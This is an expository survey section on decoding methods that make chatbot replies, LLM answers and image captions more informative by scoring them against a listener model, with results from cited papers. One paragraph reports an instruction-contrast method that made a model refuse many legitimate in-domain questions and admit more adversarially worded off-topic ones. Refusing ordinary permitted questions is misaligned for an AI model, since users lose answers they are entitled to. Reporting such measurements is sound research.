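AIM uses adversarial training to make the chatbot's replies more diverse. A second network learns to tell these replies from human ones, and the chatbot learns to make them harder to tell apart. This encourages diversity because replies that vary less than human ones are easy to identify.

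For informativity, AIM trains the chatbot against a listener, q(S|T), which guesses the message from the reply. The justification is a bound on the mutual information I(S, T):

I(S, T) = H(S) + E[KL] + E[log q(S|T)] ≥ E[log q(S|T)]

H(S) is the entropy of the messages, which the chatbot can't change. KL measures how far the listener is from a perfect one. Neither can be negative, so the average log probability that the listener gives to the true message is a lower bound on the mutual information, and raising that average raises the bound. In training, the reward for each generated reply is the listener's log probability for the true message minus a running average, and the chatbot shifts probability towards replies that score above the average.

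A listener can also be generic. If it guesses the same common message whatever the reply, its guesses don't help train the chatbot. A second version, DAIM, therefore trains the chatbot and the listener symmetrically, with each acting as the other's listener.

On 2,000 test messages from Reddit, the proportion of distinct word pairs was .153 for the ordinary model, .205 for AIM, .220 for DAIM and .616 for people. Li's listener form, rebuilt on the same kind of network, scored .127, below the ordinary model, so its large gain in variety on Twitter did not carry over to Reddit. Seven judges compared replies to each of 600 messages, and preferred DAIM's to the listener form's on informativeness by 51.6% to 48.4%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and DAIM took 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary model. DAIM and the listener form did not differ significantly in relevance.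 Human replies beat DAIM's by 61.5% to 38.5%.

Some of the informative replies were also strange. The ordinary model answered "Why would he throw a lighter at you?" with "I don't know", while AIM answered "Though he didn't use a potato".

### The same formula in large language models

Large language models made the penalty form much easier to use. Li and colleagues needed an extra network to estimate how likely a reply is in general. With a large language model, a developer can get this estimate by running the same model a second time without the input.

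Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied this to models that ignore a document in their prompt. They gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times it had won. The model still answered "Two", as its older training data implied. Their method, context-aware decoding, scores each possible next word y, given a document c and a question x, as

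log p(y | c, x) + α × [log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x)]

The bracket is the mutual information between the word and the document. By Bayes' rule, as before, it equals log p(c | y, x) plus a constant, where p(c | y, x) is a listener that guesses the document from the word.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, arrived at the same formula from image generation, where developers had long used it to make pictures match their captions. In their version the thing to recover is the whole prompt, and the strength is called gamma. The formulas differ only in how they write the weights:

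| Method | Score | Listener weight when the base speaker has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | log p(reply given message) − λ log p(reply) | λ / (1 − λ) |
| Context-aware decoding | (1 + α) log p(word with document) − α log p(word without) | α |
| Classifier-free guidance | γ log p(word with prompt) − (γ − 1) log p(word without) | γ − 1 |

All strengths from here on are listener weights. The newer methods differ by applying the formula to each word and rescaling the probabilities at every step, so the result is not exactly the score of the whole text. This also lets them sample, which a reranker of finished replies does not do.

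The aim has also shifted since the 2015 chatbot, whose replies had little content whatever the message. A large language model's answer usually has plenty of content, but that content may come from its training instead of the document or instruction it was given. Such an answer is generic in the sense used here, because it would be the same whatever the document contained.

Shi and colleagues raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% at weight 1 on questions whose documents contained a deliberately altered answer. On news summaries, a weight of 0.5 improved factual consistency scores in all eight models they tried. With the same weight, Sanchez and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. For chatbots, they contrasted an edited instruction, such as one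 asking for a sad response, with the default instruction. At weight 2, people judged that the guided reply followed the edited instruction better 75% of the time, and it was no less relevant to the user's question.

### When the right answer is predictable

The formula favours words that the document makes more likely. If the model already gives the answer a high probability without the document, the document hardly changes that probability, so the formula does not favour the answer.

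Suppose a passage names an actor and the character she plays, and the question asks for the actor. The model gives her name a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.8 without it. The character's name, a wrong answer, gets 0.05 with the passage and 0.001 without. At weight 1 the actor scores 0.9 × (0.9 / 0.8), or about 1.01, and the character scores 0.05 × (0.05 / 0.001), or 2.5. The wrong answer wins because it is a better clue to the passage. (At weight 0.5 the right answer would still win, by 0.95 to 0.35.)

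Lee, Park and Lim (2026) found this error in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. Given a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" and a question about who played the part, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until context-aware decoding changed its answer to "Zooey Rice". Across six models, context-aware decoding at weight 1 gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict what the model has memorised and lost 2.1 points on ordinary passages. On ordinary passages, it got wrong 7.1% of the questions that plain sampling answered correctly. At weight 2, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points.

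Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, call this kind of damage neutral regression. In one example, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model already had the right answer, Michael Gambon, and the passage also gave it, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. Their decoder ignores the passage if the model's predictions with and without it are similar and the model is confident. If the predictions differ and the passage makes the model confident, the decoder uses the ordinary prediction with the passage. It applies a contrast only in the remaining cases, which made up 1% to 2% of the generated words. In a small test, removing the contrast altogether made almost no difference.

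Tao and Agrawal conclude that switching between memory and passage gives most of the improvement and that a contrast is rarely needed. But in Lee and colleagues' tests, the switch did barely better than plain sampling, and a better-designed contrast beat the switch by 3.8 points. The test sets probably explain much of the disagreement. Two of Tao and Agrawal's three main sets contain only questions that the model already answers correctly, so the best policy there is to keep the model's answer. That policy is the worst one when the passage contradicts the model's memory, and such passages account for half of Lee and colleagues' average.

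When a chatbot retrieves a document, there is no sure way to tell in advance whether the passage will be relevant, conflicting or irrelevant. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of improving how models use documents, including two contrastive decoders that adjust their own strength. On the two more realistic of its three datasets, the average gain across the three kinds of passage was close to zero. One of the contrastive decoders did better on irrelevant passages and worse on conflicting ones.

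### Strength, variety and garbled text

Large models also risk producing garbled replies. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a fix: at each step, the decoder discards every word whose ordinary probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. If the three replies in the earlier table were single words and the fraction were a tenth, the decoder would discard the garbled string but keep the specific reply, whose probability of 0.003 is 15% of the top reply's 0.02. This rule replaces the N-best list. It comes from contrastive decoding, a related method that subtracts the predictions of a weaker model.

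Weak guidance can even make text more fluent. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested guidance on masked diffusion models, which generate a text by filling in blanks throughout it instead of writing from left to right. It measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5, and at a weight of 4 it was between 3.6 and 11.2 times as high.

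As the guidance weight increases, variety suffers before single-attempt accuracy does. Sanchez and colleagues gave a small code-writing model 164 programming problems. At a weight of 0.1, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 11.0% to 11.8%, but the share it solved at least once in a hundred attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%. At a weight of 1, both were lower, at 8.6% and 17.6%. In another of their tests, guidance lowered the average entropy of the next word from 5.4 to 4.7. A listener who only has to recover the prompt needs only one good answer, so this kind of informativity doesn't reduce homogeneity and may increase it.

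### Choosing what to subtract

Much of the recent progress has come from choosing better comparison texts, which correspond to the distractors in the reference game.

Lee and colleagues point out that removing a document from a prompt also changes the instruction that refers to it, so they use two separate comparisons. One replaces the document with one from another question, at weight 0.5. The other replaces the instruction with its opposite, to ignore the passage and answer from memory, at weight 1. Together these gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and broke 3.7% of correct answers instead of 7.1%. The opposite instruction does little harm on ordinary passages because memory and passage lead to the same answer there.

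Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, contrasted a custom instruction with the default one, "You are a helpful assistant". One task was to answer questions in a single field, such as medicine, and refuse the rest. At a contrast weight of 1, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of off-topic questions, up from 18%, but accepted only 73% of legitimate ones, down from 99%. They then replaced the default instruction with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At weight 3, the model refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. With this replacement, though, the model refused only 5% of off-topic questions written to trick it, compared with 15% with the default instruction.

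The same paper shows that the useful range of guidance weights can be narrow. On a test of following formatting instructions, all five models improved by 1 to 8.5 points at weight 1, but at weight 2 four of them did worse than with no guidance.

According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), developers have not widely adopted classifier-free guidance for running large language models. One likely reason is that the method runs the model twice for every word, and Lee and colleagues' version takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. Prompting alone also provides part of the benefit. When Lee and colleagues told the models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they knew, scores on the two contradicting datasets rose by 3.4 and 1.2 points. Adding their contrast to that instruction raised scores by another 6.5 and 7.3 points.

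## Dialogue agents that speak in character

The mutual-information score favours replies from which a listener could guess the message. It doesn't account for who is replying, so a chatbot can give a specific answer every time and still claim to be a nurse in one reply and a student in the next. In *Will I Sound Like Me?*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) gave their chatbot a written persona, which the listener has to tell from other personas instead of guessing the message.

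### Chatbots that contradict their own persona

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) collected the PersonaChat conversations for *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Pairs of workers then played these characters and tried to get to know each other, producing about 162,000 messages. In an early trial, the workers talked about their own characters too much, so Zhang and colleagues told them to also ask questions.

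*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) adds a test of consistency. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the version Kim and colleagues used, each of 542 conversations has 31 candidate next replies: the one a person wrote, ten that follow from the persona, ten that contradict it and ten neutral ones. The chatbot's choice is the candidate it gives the highest probability per word.

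Kim and colleagues tested three chatbots, including Blender, then a leading model for open-ended chat. All three chose a contradicting reply 42% to 47% of the time, compared with 32% for random picking. The contradicting replies tended to share words with the persona but not its meaning. One persona included "I am a blonde girl with short hair". The model gave "brown" a probability of about 6% in the candidate ending "Mine is brown", but gave "blonde" only about 0.2% in the human-written reply. The comparison is rough because the surrounding sentences differ, but the same pattern held on average across the contradicting replies.

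### A listener after every word

The listener needs no training, because Kim and colleagues build it from the chatbot. They run the chatbot with the true persona and with two distractor personas, and compare how probable each next word is under the three. With i for the persona, h for the conversation so far and u_t for the next word:

L(i | h, u_1…u_t) ∝ S0(u_t | i, h, u_1…u_t−1)^β × p_t(i)

S1(u_t | i, h, u_1…u_t−1) ∝ S0(u_t | i, h, u_1…u_t−1) × L(i | h, u_1…u_t)^λ

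Here p_t(i) is the probability that the listener gave persona i before hearing the word. It starts at one third for each persona, and the listener's updated probabilities after each word become the starting point for the next. The exponent β sets how much the newest word counts relative to the earlier ones, and values above 1 made the chatbot less accurate. Kim and colleagues write λ as alpha, but it is already a weight on the listener. They set it to 2 for generating chat and 8 for the consistency test.

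Suppose the true persona is a builder, β is 1, and the reply so far is "I spend my days". The last two columns give the base speaker's probability times the listener's probability raised to the power λ.

| Next word | Probability under the true persona | Under each distractor | Listener's probability for the true persona | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "building" | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
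| "relaxing" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.00005 |
| "teaching" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.0000003 |

"Relaxing" fits all three personas equally well, so the listener's probability for the correct persona stays at one third. Its score rises relative to "teaching", which points to the wrong persona, and falls relative to "building". At λ = 2, its higher starting probability nearly makes up for this fall, but at λ = 8 "building" scores about 250 times as high. A bland reply is therefore safer than a contradiction, but it gets no reward for being consistent with every persona. A filter that only removed contradictions would never remove "I don't know".

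The pressure fades once the listener has identified the persona, because almost any further word then leaves that persona's probability near 1. But the probability resets to one third at the next reply, so the chatbot gains by mentioning its job again.

### Which other personas

Results with random distractors varied a lot from draw to draw, so Kim and colleagues trained a network to choose the distractors. For each training conversation, they looked for the distractor that best helped the chatbot rank the human reply above candidates that merely matched the persona or contradicted it. A memory with 16,000 slots stores these choices, and the chatbot looks up the two closest matches to the current conversation. Training requires knowing which candidates match or contradict the persona, so this version seems to need some of the labels that Kim and colleagues set out to avoid.

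In a comparison of distractor personas, one chatbot chose a contradicting reply 37.6% of the time with random distractors, 36.5% with the most similar personas, 35.4% with the least similar and 28.2% with learned ones. In a reference game, a distractor that closely resembles the target forces a precise description. But in dialogue, two nearly identical personas may give almost the same word probabilities, which would make it hard for the listener to distinguish them.

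### What improved

The table shows which kind of candidate two of the chatbots ranked first. The neutral column is the total minus the other three columns.

| Chatbot | Human reply | Follows from persona | Neutral | Contradicts persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender, ordinary | 18.8% | 27.3% | 11.5% | 42.4% |
| Blender, random distractors | 21.8% | 38.0% | 9.6% | 30.6% |
| Blender, learned distractors | 22.5% | 44.1% | 13.8% | 19.6% |
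| TransferTransfo, ordinary | 11.1% | 26.4% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
| TransferTransfo, random distractors | 17.5% | 40.4% | 12.4% | 29.7% |
| TransferTransfo, learned distractors | 18.8% | 45.8% | 15.7% | 19.7% |

With learned distractors, contradictions fell by more than half, mostly because more replies followed from the persona. The share of neutral replies barely changed. A separate model trained to detect contradictions reduced them much further, to 6.0% for Blender without any listener, and adding the listener lowered that only to 5.7%. Much of the later research on consistent personas also relies on labelled inference data, as *MoCoRP* (2025) describes.

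On ordinary PersonaChat conversations, Blender with learned distractors picked the human reply out of 20 candidates 29.1% of the time, up from 27.6%, and its consistency score rose from 0.85 to 0.95. That score adds a point for each persona sentence that supports the reply and subtracts one for each that contradicts it, so a chatbot can raise it by reciting the persona.

Three people judged each of 250 replies from TransferTransfo, with and without the listener. Consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, and engagingness rose from 2.48 to 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 4. With standard errors of 0.03, the gain in engagingness could be due to chance, though a gain of 0.04 remained after correcting for strict and lenient judges.

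The judges did not rate fluency or relevance. Blender's perplexity on human replies rose from 12.0 to 13.2, so it predicted them slightly less well, while its word overlap with them hardly changed. Some of the published sample replies are more worrying. When a partner hoped to become a professional soccer player, the chatbot answered "i work construction. i'm a construction worker." It told a partner recovering from alcoholism that it worked in a company and was a workaholic. The ordinary chatbot said it was sorry to hear that, then claimed to be a retired athlete, which its persona was not. The method worked well when the partner's remark suited the persona. When a partner said that running cleared their head, the chatbot, whose persona loved shopping, said that shopping did the same for it.

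Raising λ to 10 broke the grammar: "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets".

### Consistent, but interesting?

Kim and colleagues argue that words distinctive of a persona make replies more individual, which can make them more engaging. Their human ratings offer only weak support for this, and earlier evidence suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues had people hold 100 conversations with a version of their best chatbot that had a persona and 100 with a version that had none. People could pick out its persona from two options 81% of the time when it had one and 59% when it did not. With a persona, its engagingness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.50 out of 5, and its consistency rating rose only from 3.36 to 3.44. Zhang and colleagues were also better at predicting the human partner's persona from the chatbot's messages when the chatbot had no persona, perhaps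 because it talked less about itself.

*What makes a good conversation?* (2019) examines what people enjoy in a PersonaChat partner. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions of a chatbot. Reducing repetition helped most on every measure of quality. The most engaging version also asked a question in about 66% of its replies, compared with 29% for the people in the dataset. Using rarer words made the chatbot more interesting but less fluent and less sensible.

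A persona listener gives little reward for questions about the other speaker. "How long have you been studying?" is about as likely from a builder as from a nurse, so it earns no bonus, although it may be the best thing to say to a student. *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner* (2018) instead scores a chatbot on what it finds out about its partner.

Kim and colleagues also tested a listener that had to recover the chatbot's own earlier messages instead of its persona. With this listener, Blender chose the human reply 32.7% of the time on the consistency test, compared with 22.5% with learned persona distractors. Contradictions were more common than with the persona listener, at 26.4%. Human replies seem to depend more on the conversation than on the persona.

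### Replies that recover the partner's feeling

The same group later made the partner's own words the target. *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2021) starts from the observation that weakly empathetic responses are generic. For example, "It's just terrible, isn't it?" fits any misfortune. A response can also miss the point, as when someone is happy about a gift from a friend during a vacation and the reply asks about the vacation instead of the gift.

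The method first finds the words that explain the emotion. A model trained on situations labelled with 32 emotions estimates how strongly each word points to the emotion it has recognised, and the method treats the top five words as causes. Those five included 68% of the words that human annotators had unanimously chosen, compared with 49% for a random choice and 95% for a person given the same task.

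The listener then has to tell the real message from two copies in which the model has replaced the cause words. "I was sick from the flu" might become "I was laughing from the relief". The rest of each copy matches the real message, so only a reply that reflects "sick" or "flu" helps the listener.

With listener weights of 2 to 4, the method improved all three chatbots, including Blender. Three people rated each of 100 replies from 1 to 4. For Blender, empathy rose from 2.91 to 3.00, relevance from 3.12 to 3.25 and fluency from 3.46 to 3.57. In direct comparisons, people found Blender's new reply more empathetic 44.6% of the time and its ordinary reply more empathetic 37.4% of the time, with the rest tied. The margins were wider for the other two chatbots, at 42.1% to 28.8% and 46.7% to 20.0%. The raters agreed with one another only modestly (0.26 and 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement),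 so the small differences in scores may not be reliable.

Swapping only the cause words also worked slightly better than using random distractors. When people judged which Blender reply better reflected the cause words, they preferred this method by 39.6% to 32.3%.

The method shows no sign of the persona listener's weakness, probably because of its choice of target. A reply helps this method's listener only if it responds to what the partner has just said. The response can still be clumsy, as when the chatbot was told about a marathon that crossed the Grand Canal and said, "I've never been to Europe, but I've heard of it."

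### Two sets of private knowledge

Both methods treat each reply as a separate game. The earlier conversation affects the base speaker's probabilities, but the listener has no private knowledge that the chatbot must work out over several turns. The survey *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) identifies the same limitation in recursive models generally. Real cooperation often takes several turns, as in a conversation analysed in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), where several people directing a builder disagree about a block's colour and the builder has to ask questions before acting.

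Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, extend the mathematics to such cases. Each participant has private knowledge, m_S for the current speaker and m_L for the current listener, and together they are looking for an answer y. A patient knows the symptoms, a doctor knows medicine, and y is the diagnosis. With w for the conversation so far, the speaker chooses an utterance u as follows:

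S(u | m_S, w) ∝ exp(α × Σ B(m_L, y) × [log L(y | u, m_L, w) − cost(u)])

The sum runs over everything the listener might know and every possible answer. B is the speaker's belief about both, given the speaker's own knowledge. It combines the prior probabilities with how well each possible m_L explains what the listener has said. The formula reduces to the ordinary RSA speaker if the listener has no private knowledge, nobody has spoken yet, and the answer is the speaker's meaning.

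Estienne and colleagues tested it on a card game. Each of six cards has a letter, A or B, and a number, 1 or 2. One player sees the letters and the other sees the numbers, and they take turns naming positions to find the card marked A1. In one game the letters were AABBAA and the numbers 221212. The first player suggested position 1. The second saw a 2 there and suggested 5. The first saw an A at 5 and repeated it.

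Over 500 rounds, at α = 2.5, the collaborative model guessed the card more accurately than all the other models tested, including a version without memory of the conversation. Adding a hand-written rule against returning to abandoned positions helped the version without memory as the game went on. The rule made no difference to the collaborative model, because its belief update already supplies that information. Even in this game the computation is heavy, with 64 × 64 × 7 × 6, or about 172,000, combinations in one round of updating at one turn.

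The medical test was much less successful. It used template-based conversations from *MDDial* (Macherla, Luo and colleagues, 2023), with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as the base speaker. The collaborative model and ordinary RSA both found the right disease 8.5% of the time, and the base model 7.9%. There are 12 diseases in roughly equal numbers, so guessing gives about 8.3%. *MDDial* reported 47.5% for an older chatbot trained on the data, though that chatbot asked its own questions and was tested on different conversations.

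Perplexity fell from 60.8 for the base model to 15.395 with ordinary RSA and 15.362 with the collaborative model, so the collaborative extension added almost nothing to ordinary RSA. Estienne and colleagues explain that the doctor's estimate of what the patient knew stayed close to uniform, which makes the two models nearly identical. They also gave the doctor only one possible state of knowledge, so one of the two private sets was effectively empty. The method chooses from a fixed list of utterances and can't yet write its own.

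### No single object to point to

Some conversations, like reference games, have a right answer. In *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021), two players who see different views have to identify the same objects, and the listener is a model that predicts whether the partner can identify them. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand et al. (2026) built agents that ask and answer questions in Battleship and Guess Who?. Their methods raised accuracy in Guess Who? by 28 to 42 percentage points. In both games, every question can be scored by how much it narrows down the hidden board or character.

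Small talk has no such target, so the designer has to choose one, and the chatbot gets better at conveying whatever the designer chose. Replies described the chatbot when the target was its persona and addressed the partner when the target was the cause of an emotion. RSA can also score an utterance by how well it answers the question at hand, but in small talk that question changes from turn to turn, and often nobody has asked one. When the partner in PersonaChat mentioned recovering from alcoholism, the human reply was "congrats for trying to get back on the road", which identifies no persona and would suit someone recovering from almost anything.

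## Captions that tell one picture from another

Captioning, unlike small talk, has a fixed target. A reader who sees two pictures and a caption for one of them either picks the right picture or doesn't. Researchers call this task contrastive or discriminative captioning. It is the reference game with cartoons or photographs instead of coloured shapes.

Ordinary captioners play this game badly. A captioner is a network that learns from pictures people have described how probable each caption is for a given picture. Those people saw one picture at a time and had no reason to mention what set it apart from another, so "An airplane is flying in the sky" is a good caption for thousands of photographs. Training data for the game would be expensive to collect, because the right description of a picture depends on which other pictures appear with it. Three groups of researchers therefore kept an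 ordinary captioner as the base speaker and added a listener only when generating a caption.

### Reranking sampled captions

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, used 10,020 clip-art scenes of characters with animals, toys and food, each with up to six captions. In one pair of scenes, "the owl is wearing a hat" is true of the target, but only "the owl is sitting in the tree" lets a reader identify it, because the other scene has no tree.

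Their system has two networks, and both learned from the ordinary captions. The base speaker learned to caption a single scene. The listener received a caption, the scene it belonged to and a random other scene, and learned to give the right scene the higher probability. To describe a target, the system draws 100 captions at random from the base speaker and keeps the one with the highest score:

score(u) = S0(u | target)^0.02 × L(target | u)^0.98

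Dividing both exponents by 0.02 gives the base speaker a weight of 1 and the listener a weight of 49. The weights are far apart, but the two probabilities also vary on very different scales. Suppose caption A is 100 times as likely as caption B under the base speaker. If the listener gives the target 60% after A and 95% after B, B scores higher. If the listener gives it 90% after A and 95% after B, A scores higher, because B's small gain doesn't make up for its less natural wording. The base speaker mainly matters in near-ties, where an odd sentence could otherwise score highest because of a quirk in the listener.

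Human raters scored the captions for fluency from 1 to 5. Captions chosen using the listener alone were less fluent. A speaker exponent of 0.02 raised the score to 4.8, the same as the plain captioner's, with little loss of accuracy. Larger exponents made the captions generic. For one pair of scenes, the caption was "a hamburger on the ground" with no weight on the speaker, "mike is holding the burger" at 0.1, and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.2.

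The number of sampled captions mattered more. On the development scenes, people picked the right scene 66% of the time when the system sampled one caption, which amounts to using the plain captioner. Accuracy rose to 75% with ten captions, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

For the final test, Andreas and Klein used 200 pairs that differed by up to four objects and 200 hard pairs that differed by exactly one. Guessing would score 50%.

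| Captioner | All pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 64% | 53% |
| Contrastive training | 69% | 58% |
| Sampling and reranking | 81% | 68% |

On the hard pairs, the ordinary captioner barely helped readers, and with the reranker's captions they still chose the wrong picture about one time in three. The task was also easier than captioning real photographs, because the networks received each scene as a list of its objects and actions and did not have to recognise them. A cruder system, which described only the objects missing from the distractor, reached 78% on all development pairs and 69% on the hard ones, compared with 83% and 73% for the reranker. The cruder system needs such lists, whereas the reranker in principle does not.

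### Putting the listener into training

The contrastive training in the table comes from Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*. Their network describes one object in a photograph that contains others of the same kind. For a description S of an object R, training raises

log [ p(S | R) / Σ p(S | R′) ]

where the sum runs over the candidate objects in the same photograph, including R. This is the mutual information objective from the chatbots, with the neighbouring objects as distractors. After this training, the network described a cat as "a cat laying on the left", where ordinary training had produced "a cat laying on a bed" for a photograph with two cats.

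Mao and colleagues also had descriptions that people had written specifically to tell one object from another, which Andreas and Klein wanted to do without. One worker described an object among two to four of its kind, and a second worker clicked on the object that the description seemed to mean. Descriptions that failed were sent back for rewriting, and the final collection contained 104,560. Judges rated 20.4% of the network's descriptions as good as or better than human ones, up from 15.9% with ordinary training. Andreas and Klein's version of the method had only ordinary captions to learn from, so its 69% may understate what it can do.

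A trained-in listener would be faster than the reranker, which has to write and score 100 captions for every picture. Andreas and Klein therefore tried to "compile" the reranker into a single network that takes both scenes and writes one caption. They trained it on captions the reranker had chosen. People succeeded 69% of the time with its captions, which was not significantly better than the plain captioner's 66% and far below the reranker's 83%. On pairs with one difference, it scored 44%, below chance. Andreas and Klein suggest that the network was too shallow, or that the random pairs it trained on were too easy to tell apart to teach it anything about contrast.

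White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, had more success by training on the listener's verdict itself. Their speaker takes in the target and the distractors, produces a description u, and learns to reduce

−log L(target | u) + cost(u)

where the cost grows with length. White and colleagues call this amortizing, since the speaker pays for the reasoning during training and afterwards needs only one pass, like an ordinary captioner. In a game with three patches of colour, their speaker led a separately trained machine listener to the right patch 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a speaker that ignored the distractors. In a game with simple shapes it matched a reranker.

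Another version of the speaker, trained only on whether the listener had guessed right, failed to learn the colour game at all. The successful speaker had much more information to learn from, because it received a correction for each word through the listener's network.

However, this loss does not compare the wording with human language. White and colleagues measured how probable the descriptions were under a language model trained on human descriptions, and their fast speaker scored below even the reranker. This is language drift, and they could not say whether the new wording was creative or merely malformed, because no person acted as a listener.

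### Emitter and suppressor

Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, got rid of the separate listener. Their method runs the same captioner on the target and on the distractor, and scores each possible next word by

log p(word | target, caption so far) − s × log p(word | distractor, caption so far)

The first term, the emitter, favours words that suit the target, and the second, the suppressor, penalises words that suit the distractor. Li and colleagues used the same penalty form for chatbots, but here the penalty is based on one particular picture instead of everything else the speaker might be describing. A strength of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a listener weight of 1, and 0.7 to about 2.3.

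The score is a sum over words, so beam search can use it from the first word. In one illustration, the target is a black-throated blue warbler and the distractor species is the black and white warbler. The captioner's ordinary description starts with the white belly. The black and white warbler also has a white belly, so "white" is likely for both birds and loses most of its score, and the caption starts with "blue throat" instead.

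Vedantam and colleagues first tested the method on photographs of birds. They collected 3,161 combinations of a photograph, its species and a similar species, each with five descriptions that people had written to distinguish the pictured bird from the similar species. They scored captions with CIDEr-D, which counts word sequences shared with the human descriptions and gives more credit for distinctive ones. The plain captioner scored 12.3. Sampling ten captions from the same captioner and reranking them scored 15.8, and emitter-suppressor search with a beam of ten scored 18.5. Reranking needed 100 captions to reach a similar score, 18.8.

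A better listener would not have fixed the reranker, because the ten sampled captions it chose from seldom included a good one. When Vedantam and colleagues ranked the captions on the validation set by the listener's score alone, a specially trained listener reached 14.7, the simple ratio of the two probabilities 13.9, and a random choice 13.4.

They then used COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs, and asked people which of two photographs a caption described. For pairs that were similar according to an image-recognition network, people chose correctly 89.0% of the time with the new captions and 74.6% with ordinary ones. For 1,000 harder pairs, whose ordinary captions also overlapped most, the figures were 74.1% and 52.5%. The ordinary captioner had produced the same caption for both photographs in 539 of those harder pairs, so readers could only guess.

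People in this test chose between two photographs, so a wrong caption could still lead them to the right one. One published example describes a street sign as "a police officer directing traffic at a bus stop", but readers did not pick the right photograph.

The caption depends on the choice of distractor. For a Tennessee warbler, which has light green wings and a white eyebrow, the caption mentioned the eyebrow when the distractor was the greenish mourning warbler, and the green when it was the black-and-white warbler. An irrelevant distractor makes the caption worse. When Vedantam and colleagues contrasted a photograph of an airliner with a randomly chosen photograph, the output was "Virgin virgin airliners taxiing airplane at terminal underpass". The ordinary caption would have been enough to tell the two pictures apart. Even with sensible distractors, the bird captions sometimes contained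 repetitions such as "green green green".

The method also cannot help, at any strength setting, when people describe two things in the same words whenever they see them separately. The captioner then gives both the same probabilities, leaving nothing to contrast. One pair of wedding photographs got the same caption before and after the contrast was applied.

### One character at a time

Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, also intervened at each step, but used the Rational Speech Act equations to do it. Their captioner writes captions one character at a time. For each possible next character, the listener computes how probable the target picture has become. The character's score is its ordinary probability times the listener's probability raised to the power λ, which Cohn-Gordon and colleagues call alpha and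 set to 5. The listener's belief after the chosen character carries over to the next step. Kim and colleagues later built their persona listener in almost the same way, with personas in place of pictures.

The arithmetic is the same for whole words, which are easier to follow. Suppose the target is a red double-decker bus, the distractor is a double-decker of another colour, and the caption so far is "a". The listener starts by giving each picture a probability of 50%.

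| Next word | Probability for the target | Probability for the distractor | Listener's probability for the target | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| "double" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With no weight on the listener, the next word is "double" because the captioner gives it a higher probability than "red". "Red" scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.46. At λ = 1, the captioner continues from "a red" and produces "a red double decker bus".

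After "red", the belief in the target rises from 50% to 94% by ordinary Bayesian updating. The published update gives 99.6% because it multiplies by the captioner's probability a second time, which counts the newest character twice. As with the personas, the higher belief makes later choices depend less on telling the pictures apart. Carrying the belief forward seems to matter little, since accuracy fell only from 68.0% to 67.4% when Cohn-Gordon and colleagues reset it before every character.

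They chose characters because the speaker has to weigh every possible next symbol, and there are about 30 characters but about 20,000 words in the vocabulary. The test used groups of ten similar pictures, such as ten buses, so guessing would score 10%. The captions identified the target 68.0% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the same captioner without a listener. On a second set, made of picture regions that people had described in similar words, the figures were 65.9% and 47.5%.

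These tests used a model to judge the captions. Mao and colleagues had noticed that a network may communicate better with itself than with anyone else. Their system located the right object for 81% of the descriptions it had generated but only 61% of those written by people, although its descriptions were also shorter. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues therefore trained a second captioner on a separate half of the data and used Bayes' rule to turn it into a listener, which served as the judge. This stops a captioner from judging its own captions, but two networks of the same design may still share habits that people don't.

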